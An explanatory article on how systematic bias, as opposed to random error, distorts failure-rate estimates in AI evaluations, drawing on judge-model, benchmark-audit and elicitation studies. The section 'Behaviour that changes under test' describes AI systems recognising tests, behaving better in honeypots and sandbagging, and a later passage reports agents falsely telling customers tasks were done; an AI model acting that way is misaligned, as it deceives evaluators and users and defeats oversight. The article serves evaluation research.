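# Systematic measurement bias and failure-rate estimates in AI evaluations

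## How does measurement bias differ from random error in a failure-rate estimate?

An AI evaluation estimates how often a system fails at something or does something it should not do. Evaluators run the system on a set of tasks, a grader decides which outputs count as failures, and the share of failures is the estimated failure rate. Careful evaluators add an error bar to show random error, which comes from testing on these particular tasks and not on others like them. The bar shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Bias is an error that stays the same however many tasks the evaluators add, so an estimate can have a narrow error bar and still be wrong by several times the bar's width.

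In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator sends a chatbot 1,000 requests for dangerous help. A second language model, the *grader*, compares each reply with a written definition of failure and flags 30 replies as failures, so the *observed failure rate*, $p$, is 3%. A panel of careful experts applying the same definition to all 1,000 replies would find 20 failures, so the *true failure rate*, $\theta$, is 2%. Both rates apply only to a stated set of tasks and conditions, not to the chatbot in general. In other evaluations the grader may be a classifier, a suite of software tests or a person, but the arithmetic is the same.

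The judge missed 2 of the 20 real failures and flagged 12 of the 980 replies that were fine, so it counted 30 failures instead of 20. Its *detection rate*, $d$, the share of real failures that it marks as failures, is 18/20, or 90%. Its *false-alarm rate*, $f$, the share of non-failures that it marks as failures, is 12/980, or about 1.2%. The difference $d - f$ is the grader's *separation*, $J$, also called Youden's J, which is 0.89 here. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1, and a grader that flags failures and non-failures at the same rate has a $J$ of 0 and carries no information.

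When a failure is the "positive" case, as it is throughout here, statisticians usually call $d$ the sensitivity or true positive rate, and $1 - f$ the specificity. The literature sometimes uses the opposite convention. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, estimates accuracy, so it treats a correct answer as the positive case, which makes $d$ the specificity and $1 - f$ the sensitivity. $J$ is the same under both conventions.

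The judge would be unnecessary if experts had read all 1,000 replies. In practice, evaluators get trusted labels for a smaller *calibration sample*, a set of outputs that have both a trusted label and the grader's label, and use it to estimate $d$ and $f$.

Real graders can do much worse than the invented judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives counts for exact match, a grader that accepts an answer only if it matches a reference answer. Exact match rejected all 26 wrong answers in the sample, so $d$ is 100%. It also rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, some because they paraphrased the reference and others because the reference was partly wrong, so $f$ is 42%. The true failure rate of these 141 answers is 18%, but the observed rate is 52%. That is an error of 34 points, while the usual 95% error bar for a sample of this size is about 8 points either way.

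### Splitting the error in two

Go back to the chatbot and imagine that the evaluator repeats the whole exercise many times, each time with 1,000 fresh requests of the same kind. One run might give 2.6% and the next 3.5%. Write $\hat p$ for the share flagged in a single run and keep $p$ for the value around which the runs scatter, here 3%. The error of one run then has two parts:

$$\hat p - \theta = (\hat p - p) + (p - \theta)$$

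The first bracket is the *random error*, which differs from run to run and averages to zero. The second is the *systematic bias*, $b$, which is +1 point in every run. *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines evaluation bias as the expected value of the estimate minus the true value. That paper estimates capability, so a positive bias makes the system look better than it is. In a failure-rate estimate, a positive $b$ makes the system look worse than it is, and a negative $b$ makes the failure rate look too low.

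To see what more data does, square the error and average over runs. The cross term disappears because the random part averages to zero, and what remains is the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Only the second term depends on $n$, the number of outputs. In squared percentage points, the first term stays at 1, while the second falls from 0.29 at $n = 1{,}000$ to 0.03 at $n = 10{,}000$. The 9,000 additional outputs therefore reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error only from 1.14 percentage points to 1.01.

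Whether bias or random error is the larger problem depends on the sample size. The square root of the second term is the standard error, which equals the bias at $n = p(1-p)/b^2$, or about 290 outputs here. With 100 outputs, the standard error is 1.7 points, which is larger than the bias. Well past 290, more outputs barely reduce the total error.

The bias $b$ is constant even though the judge does not make the same mistake on every reply. The 2 missed failures lower the count and the 12 false alarms raise it, so $b$ is a net effect of 10 replies in 1,000, which stays the same when the evaluation is repeated. A language model acting as judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* splits the judge's error in the same way, into a systematic part, which is the mean over runs, and a fluctuation around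 it. Averaging several runs of the judge shrinks the fluctuation but leaves the systematic part unchanged.

This matters in practice because people usually respond to an unstable result by adding data. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue that when rankings based on judged comparisons are unstable, leaderboard operators run more comparisons, which narrows the interval around a biased number. They fitted a statistical model with explicit bias terms to MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 had judged. Longer replies won more often regardless of their quality. On my reading of their coefficient (0.163, 95% interval 0.058 to 0.268), one standard deviation of extra length raises the odds of winning by about 18%.

 

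Doubling the size of the leaderboard does not stop length from affecting that judge's decisions. However, the estimate depends on the form of Katoch and colleagues' model, and they say that nobody has yet validated such corrected rankings at scale. More data also fails to remove bias when evaluating product changes. Schultzberg (2026) writes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that if a judge scores the old and new versions differently, more tasks "merely make the biased estimate more precise".

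### What happens to the confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval is meant to contain the true value in about 95% of repeated evaluations. The usual interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96$ standard errors. With a true failure rate of 2% and a bias of +1 percentage point, the normal approximation gives the following results.

| Outputs ($n$) | Standard error (points) | Half-width of the interval (points) | Intervals that contain the true 2% |
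|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 54% |
| 3,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 | less than 0.01% |

At $n = 1{,}000$, the bias is 1.85 standard errors and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The interval therefore reaches down to 2% only if random error raises the estimate by no more than about a tenth of a standard error, which happens in a little over half of all runs. At $n = 10{,}000$, the bias is 5.9 standard errors, and the interval contains 2% only if random error lowers the estimate by at least 3.9 standard errors. At every size in the table, the intervals contain 3% about 95% of the time, so as they narrow around 3%, they exclude 2% more often.

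Simulations with noisier judges show the same pattern. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that gave the right verdict 60%, 70% or 80% of the time on both kinds of output. Intervals built on the raw judge scores showed "severe undercoverage", while several methods that used a calibration sample had coverage near the nominal level. The raw intervals did well in one case, when exactly half of the outputs were in each true class. The two kinds of mistake then cancel and $b$ is zero, even for a judge that is wrong 40% of the time, but an evaluator cannot rely on this when the failure rate is 2%.

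### What the standard error bars assume

Much of the current advice on error bars starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and writes the score on question $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the expected score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is a random part with mean zero. The quantity he wants to estimate, the "true" mean score, is by definition the average of $s$ over the population. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt n$, and the 95% interval is the familiar 1.96 standard errors on each side.

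This model has no separate term for grader error. If a judge scores the same answer inconsistently, the variation goes into $\epsilon_i$ and correctly increases the standard error. If the judge consistently misreads a certain kind of answer, the error becomes part of the expected score $x_i$, and therefore of the "true" mean. When flagged outputs are scored 1 and all others 0, Miller's interval estimates the flag rate $p$, which equals the true failure rate $\theta$ only when the bias $b$ is zero.

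The formulas are meant to measure only sampling error, and they do that well. But evaluators also make mistakes with sampling error. Some tests have several questions about the same passage, so the answers are not independent. Miller found that on one such test, DROP, accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. He also recommends comparing two systems question by question, which removes the variation they share, and calculates that under plausible assumptions an evaluation needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference. At that size, the chatbot's interval contains the true rate 54% of the time.

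Later work has mostly refined the treatment of sampling error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars from the Central Limit Theorem, the result behind Miller's formulas, suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but understate the uncertainty on small, specialised ones. For example, if a system fails 2% of the time and is tested on 100 prompts with a perfect grader, about 13% of such runs will contain no failures, and the simple formula will then give an error bar of zero. The software library *evalci* (2026) provides ready-made clustered and paired error bars. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy over the wider population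 of similar questions. Which of the two is being estimated determines how wide the error bar should be. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 42% would distort estimates of both.

### How metrologists treat a known bias

Metrology, the science of measurement, has dealt with biased instruments for much longer. Its standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), better known by its subtitle, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. The Guide makes the same distinction between random and systematic error. Random error has an expected value of zero, and more observations usually reduce it. When a systematic effect is recognised and large enough to matter, the Guide prescribes correcting for it and including the uncertainty of the correction in the final error bar.

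The Guide gives the example of a voltmeter, which slightly disturbs the circuit it measures by an amount that depends on its electrical impedance and that of the resistor under test. The metrologist calculates the disturbance and corrects for it. Neither impedance is known exactly, so the correction is slightly uncertain, and the stated result includes that uncertainty. The Guide warns against confusing this uncertainty with the bias, because even a large bias can be known with little uncertainty.

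Applied to the chatbot, the recipe looks like this. Suppose a calibration sample puts the bias at +1 point with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 points. The evaluator subtracts 1 point from the observed 3% and combines the two independent uncertainties by adding their squares. At $n = 10{,}000$ the combined standard uncertainty is $\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.35$ points, and the result is 2.0% ± 0.7. This interval is about twice as wide as the uncorrected one, and it is in the right place. More requests still help only up to a limit, since the 0.3 remains, but a floor of 0.3 points is much better than a floor of 1. (Subtracting a fixed amount is a simplification. A proper correction works through $d$ and $f$.)

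The 0.3 remains because, as the Guide notes, a random component of uncertainty in one measurement can become systematic in another that uses the first result as an input. The sampling error in a calibration sample is random when the evaluator draws the sample. Once the bias estimate is fixed, the same error enters every later score that relies on it, and only more calibration labels will reduce it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the metrologists' two steps to judge models, providing a corrected estimate and a matching interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that both can become unstable when the calibration sample is small.

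The analogy has two limits. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that the Guide covers quantities, such as lengths and voltages, and does not address class labels. A grader's verdict on a single output is a class label, but the Guide's logic still fits the failure rate, which is a quantity. The more serious limit is that the Guide's procedure works only for recognised effects. According to the JCGM Guide, an unrecognised effect cannot be included in the stated uncertainty, although it contributes to the error. An evaluator without a calibration sample is close to that position, since they may know that the judge errs but not in which direction or by how much. They can still be cautious in other ways, such as by using a guard band, a margin between the limit a system must meet and the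 stricter measured value at which it passes.

### Whether the grader is right, and whether the definition is

So far, "failure" has meant whatever the written definition says. A failure-rate estimate can be wrong because the grader applies that definition incorrectly or because the definition doesn't match the failures people care about. Since both problems can produce a wrong number, they are easy to confuse.

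Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example from automated driving in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, the times when the automated system stopped driving the car. Even a perfectly accurate count of these does not rank the companies by safety, because they chose different routes and conditions and because a disengagement is not a crash.

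Whether the exact-match grader made errors depends on how failure is defined. If a failure is a wrong answer, the grader raised 48 false alarms. If a failure is an answer that does not match the reference, the same verdicts contain no errors, and the problem lies in the definition instead. Metrologists also have to define what they are measuring, and the definition must be more precise when they want a more precise answer. The Guide gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Stating its length to the nearest micrometre requires stating the temperature and pressure too, which is unnecessary to the nearest millimetre.

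The chatbot evaluation might count as a failure any reply that goes along with a dangerous request. Suppose that only 8 of the 20 real failures contain instructions that would work. A flawless grader would then report a failure rate of 2%, while the rate of replies with working instructions would be 0.8%. This 1.2-point gap behaves numerically like any other bias, in that testing more requests will not close it. But the calibration sample described earlier cannot reveal it, because the experts labelled the replies by the same definition as the judge. To measure the gap, someone has to write down the narrower definition and relabel at least some of the replies.

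## Where does bias enter an AI evaluation, and in which direction does it push?

Each stage of an AI evaluation can bias the estimated failure rate. People write the tasks and the tests or answer keys that define a correct result. Evaluators choose the system's prompts and tools, the system responds, and a grader marks the responses. The calibration sample from the chatbot example would reveal only grading errors, because the experts who relabel the replies take the requests, the prompts and the chatbot's behaviour as given.

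Whether an error raises or lowers the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. On a capability test, a failure is a task the system did not complete, so the score is 100% minus the failure rate. On a safety test, a failure is something the system should not have done, such as helping with a dangerous request. An error that hides what a system can do therefore raises the failure rate on a capability test and lowers it on a safety test.

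### Tasks and answer keys

Software benchmarks usually grade by running code, so human judgment enters earlier, when someone writes the tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The system receives a bug description and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix then determine whether its change passes. The developers wrote those tests to check one fix, and some of the tests reject other fixes that work just as well.

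In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. In 26, they checked for functions that the description did not mention, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults. For example, the tests for one problem, which involves changing how a tool draws diagrams, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so the tests crash on a correct solution that uses a different one.

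OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. If a system would write a correct fix for 95% of the problems, but the tests for the flawed ones reject everything it writes, its observed failure rate is 20.6% instead of 5%. About three quarters of its recorded failures are then correct fixes that the tests rejected. The same tests add 8 points to a true failure rate of 50%. Overly strict tests inflate the failure rate most for the best systems, because those systems write the most correct fixes that can be rejected. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, which is a failure rate of 19.1%.

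Auditing the problems that a model fails can reveal tests that are too strict, but it is a poor way to find lax ones, because a problem whose test lets bad work through looks solved and is probably among the 362 that OpenAI left out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides evidence on lax tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It found that the projects' maintainers would not accept roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. If that held for a system that scored 60%, its failure rate would be 40% by the tests' standard and 70% by the maintainers'. Part of this gap probably comes from different definitions of failure, since a maintainer can turn down code that works.

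Leaked answers also lower the measured failure rate. The SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public, and language models learn from public code. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that was not in the task description, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for at most 6.2 points of the score. That count excludes leaks on easier tasks, which the model might have solved anyway.

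OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so both would overlook any broken tasks the filter missed.

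This audit checked for lax tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged these to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. Most of the other faults make tasks unfairly hard, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are incomplete or misleading.

Systems pass some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so a score can't be corrected by assuming that they fail them all. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a system with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and a system may also guess an unstated requirement or look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*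 reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The share of broken tasks therefore shows how much of a benchmark is suspect, but not how far the score is off or even in which direction.

Errors in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, made failure rates too high. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), came out on 12 June. It addressed errors in 42% of problems and left a set of 338. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old failure rates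 were too high by less than 42 percentage points, because a wrong answer key does not change the result for a system that would have failed the problem anyway.

Sometimes the fault is in the computer set-up, not the task. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Epoch AI runs only the 484 SWE-bench Verified problems that it has validated on its own machines. Its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

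### Elicitation

Once the tasks exist, evaluators have to get the system to show what it can do. This work is called *elicitation*, and it includes the wording of the prompts, the tools and software around the model (its *scaffolding*), the number of attempts and sometimes additional training. If elicitation is weak, the system fails at tasks it could have done. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats capability results as lower bounds. A success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right method.

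Barnett and Thiergart's main example is from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. Its single-attempt failure rate was therefore 29%, compared with 95% in the original test. This case dates from 2024, and they suggest, with little confidence, that later systems trained to act as agents may depend less on scaffolding. The 66-point gap is therefore a single past result, not a correction to apply to current models.

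The 71% and 100% figures are both correct, but they apply to different numbers of attempts. METR's finding about rejected code also depends on the test conditions. A human developer would revise their work after feedback, but the agents could not. METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

On a safety test, weak elicitation makes the system look safer than it is. If the evaluators ask for dangerous help clumsily, the system may refuse or give a useless answer, and the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate for people who try harder. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse evaluation works only if the evaluators are better than potential attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. A misuse evaluation needs to cover only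 what people could draw out of the system. It is harder to set an upper limit on what a system could do when acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found.

### Behaviour that changes under test

In the cases so far, the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could change if a system recognises that it is being tested. It might behave well when researchers tempt it to misbehave, in what they call a honeypot, but worse in real use, which makes the failure rate on the safety test too low. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, known as *sandbagging*, which makes the capability score too low. Developers might then protect the system less than they should.

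The size of the first effect depends on how often the system recognises a test and on how much better it then behaves. Let $r$ be the share of test requests that it recognises, $\theta_r$ its true failure rate on those, and $\theta_u$ its true failure rate on the rest, which is also its failure rate in use. The true failure rate on the test is then

$$\theta = r\,\theta_r + (1-r)\,\theta_u$$

The chatbot in the earlier example has a true failure rate of 2% on the 1,000 test requests. If it recognised 40% of them as tests and never failed on those, its failure rate in use would be 2%/0.6, or 3.3%. If it recognised 90%, the rate in use would be 20%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the recognised requests are otherwise like the rest. Under that assumption, the bias grows slowly at first and then very fast as recognition becomes more common.

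A better grader does not help here, because the replies in the test really were fine. Additional training can sometimes force a sandbagging system to show what it can do, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires people to supply examples of the ability. Nobody could do this for a kind of security flaw that has not been discovered yet. Bad behaviour in a honeypot shows a problem, but good behaviour may mean either that the system is safe or that it recognised the test.

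### Graders that raise false alarms

Studies of how well models resist attacks usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. This is a failure rate, and a judge model normally decides whether the model complied. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such verdicts with human labels. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests, and put them to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five methods: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR.

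A judge called StrongREJECT screened all the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They scored each one from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The labellers assessed whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and obtained 4,272 more labels through the company Labelbox. They reviewed 90 of Labelbox's assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

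Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, but another passage gives 6,442. The text also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are more likely to be right than the percentages, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls toward the harmful end of the scale. If the counts are right, 78% of the labelled outputs were StrongREJECT's false alarms.

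This 78% is not the judge's false-alarm rate, $f$, which is a share of all harmless outputs, including those that the judge passed. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so the data give neither $f$ nor the detection rate, $d$. The false-alarm rate could be tiny. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 replies to a request, and evaluators usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. If all 10,000 replies are harmless and the judge independently flags each with a probability of one in 10,000, the attack will still count as successful on about 63% of requests. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

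Their correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but does not add back the failures the judge missed, so the corrected rate is still somewhat too low whenever the judge misses any. In the chatbot example, 18 of the 30 flagged replies were real failures, so the precision is 60% and the corrected failure rate is 1.8%. The true rate is 2%, because the judge also missed 2 failures.

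The title refers to the accuracy of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier released with HarmBench. The researchers tested them on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. It also varied with what they were judging:

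- **Attack and model.** On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. The smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge overall.
- **Topic.** Accuracy differed between categories of harm and between individual requests. On the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, the average rose to 70%.

Changing the threshold for calling an output harmful would not have solved the problem. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output above a randomly chosen harmless one. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, where 0.5 is chance. Combining judges did not reliably help either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

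The comparison with a coin flip applies only to difficult outputs. The sample contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it lacked the plain refusals that almost any judge marks correctly. Suppose a judge is right on all of 900 plain refusals and on 55% of 100 difficult outputs. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The 55% figure matters more for an attack success rate, because that rate is based on the number of flagged outputs. The 95.5% figure helps explain how a judge can do well when its developers validate it and badly in this audit.

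### Graders that miss failures

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured misses as well as false alarms. It used 100 model outputs, 50 that a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful and 50 that a majority had labelled harmless. Another language model rewrote them as bullet points, as news and as a story, without changing their meaning. New human labels for the rewritten outputs agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so any larger change in a judge's verdicts came from style.

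Rewriting the outputs as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate, $1 - d$, from 12% to 36% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 22% to 14%. Half of the outputs were harmful, and the rewriting did not change how harmful they were. The classifier flagged 55% of the original outputs but only 39% of the stories, so its bias went from +5 percentage points to −11.

The exact size of the 24-point rise is uncertain because it corresponds to 12 outputs out of 50 and is the largest of the twelve changes that Eiras and colleagues measured with four judges and three styles. On the stories, ShieldGemma's miss rate also rose, from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard missed slightly less but raised more false alarms. Bullet points made every judge slightly more accurate. Deliberate attacks on the judge had much larger effects than style. WildGuard, the most accurate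 judge on the original outputs, missed all 50 harmful ones under two of these attacks.

For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, a confident report can hide a failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told the customer a task was done when the database showed that it was not. These false successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts, and also gave judges the full task specification, but the best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.65. Judges gave higher completion scores to transcripts that contained confident language, whatever the outcome. This pushes measured failure rates down, though an AUROC does not show by how much. The paper is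 a single-author workshop study. It sorted the failures by their wording, but a human check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

### Judges that err in opposite directions

The direction of a judge's bias can depend on which language model it uses. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on Android phones. Human annotators found that 47.2% had failed. The researchers then ran each of six judging methods, including SPA-Bench and A3, with five language models. They treat success as the positive case, so the table below converts their published precision, recall and balanced accuracy into the terms used here.

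| Method and model | Detection rate ($d$) | False-alarm rate ($f$) | Observed failure rate (true rate 47.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 1.8% | 29.2% |
| SPA-Bench, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 4.5% | 42.5% |
| SPA-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 21.5% | 54.7% |
| A3 (last screen only), GPT-5-mini | 93% | 38.1% | 63.9% |

The SPA-Bench method underestimates the failure rate by 18 points with one judge model and overestimates it by 7.5 points with another. All the judges evaluated the same attempts, so none of this difference comes from the agents.

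Wang and colleagues examined the attempts that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, and 30 of these were successful attempts that the judges had rejected. The judges often relied too much on the last screenshot and overlooked evidence that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen there were 78, and 71 of these were failed attempts that the judges had accepted. Typically the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, for example by choosing a car park that was not the nearest.

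GPT-5-mini looks strict and Qwen looks lenient on these hard cases, but this pattern does not hold for every method. In the table, GPT-5-mini is too lenient with the SPA-Bench method and much too strict with the A3 method, which shows it only the last screen. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a language model will have the same bias in a new judge, because the bias depends on the combination of model, instructions and evidence.

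Human graders disagree as well. Pairs of annotators in this study gave the same verdict on 88.4% of attempts on average, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. When two annotators disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show whether human labels tend to overcount or undercount failures.

### Directions and sizes

The sizes below are in different units, so they cannot be added. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the direction given for capability scores is the way the same fault would push the score if it occurred in a capability test.

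| Source of bias | Measured failure rate | Capability score | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that reject correct work | Too high | Too low | Flaws, mostly of this kind, in 82 of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed (OpenAI) |
| Errors in problems or answer keys | Too high in FrontierMath | Too low in FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems (Epoch AI) |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Too low | Too high | Main fault in 4.1% or 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, depending on the reviewers (OpenAI) |
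| Leaked solutions | Too low | Too high | 31 almost impossible tasks solved, at most 6.2 points (OpenAI) |
| Weak elicitation | Too high on capability tests, too low on safety tests | Too low | 5% against 71% for the same model in a 2024 case (Barnett and Thiergart) |
| Recognition of the test | Too low on safety tests | Too low if the system sandbags | Barnett and Thiergart describe the mechanism but give no size |
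| False alarms by the grader | Too high | Too low | 78% of labelled outputs that one judge had flagged, going by the counts (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) |
| Failures missed by the grader | Too low | Too high | Miss rate up from 12% to 36% when only style changed (Eiras and colleagues) |
| Choice of model for the judge | Either | Either | 29.2% to 54.7% with one method, true rate 47.2% (calculated from Wang and colleagues) |

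## How do a grader's errors change the estimated failure rate?

Most graders both miss failures, which lowers the observed failure rate, and raise false alarms, which raises it, so the two errors partly cancel. The balance depends on the system under test as well as the grader, because a system that fails more often gives the grader more failures to miss and fewer successes to mark as failures. The same grader can therefore underestimate the failure rate of a bad system and overestimate that of a good one.

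### The equation and its crossing point

Real failures make up a share $\theta$ of the outputs. The grader flags a share $d$ of them, which adds $d\theta$ to the observed rate. The remaining outputs make up a share $1-\theta$, and the grader flags a share $f$ of those, which adds $f(1-\theta)$. Statisticians call this way of adding up separate cases the law of total probability:

$$p = d\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (d-f)\theta$$

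In the chatbot example, detected failures contribute 90% of 2%, or 1.8%, and false alarms contribute 1.2%, which gives the observed 3%.

The observed failure rate is a linear function of the true rate. It is $f$ for a system that never fails and $d$ for a system that always fails. The slope is the separation $J$, so if $J$ is 0.5 and the true failure rate falls by 10 percentage points, the observed rate falls by 5. As long as $d$ is larger than $f$, only random error can bring the observed rate below $f$.

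Subtracting $\theta$ gives the bias:

$$b = f(1-\theta) - (1-d)\theta$$

The two terms balance when the true rate is

$$\theta^* = \frac{f}{f + 1 - d}$$

The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below this crossing point and too low when it is above. The chatbot's judge has a crossing point of about 11%, so it overstates a failure rate of 2% and would understate one of 30%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same result for accuracy. The judge in its simulations accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%. In terms of failures, $d$ is 70%, $f$ is 10% and the crossing point is 25%.

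The table below applies the equation to that judge and to graders from the earlier sections. The two SPA-Bench judges come from the Android study by Wang and colleagues.

| Grader | $d$ | $f$ | Crossing point | Observed if true rate is 2% | Observed if 10% | Observed if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 1.8% | 4% | 3% | 8% | 31% |
| Chatbot judge (invented) | 90% | 1.2% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 46% |
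| Simulated judge | 70% | 10% | 25% | 11% | 16% | 40% |
| SPA-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 21.5% | 73% | 23% | 29% | 57% |
| Exact match | 100% | 42% | 100% | 43% | 48% | 71% |

The Android agents failed 47.2% of the time. The Qwen judge understated this rate because its crossing point is lower than 47.2%, and the Claude judge overstated it because its crossing point is higher. Exact match missed no wrong answers in its sample, so its crossing point is 100% and it can only overstate the failure rate. A grader that never marks a success as a failure can only understate it.

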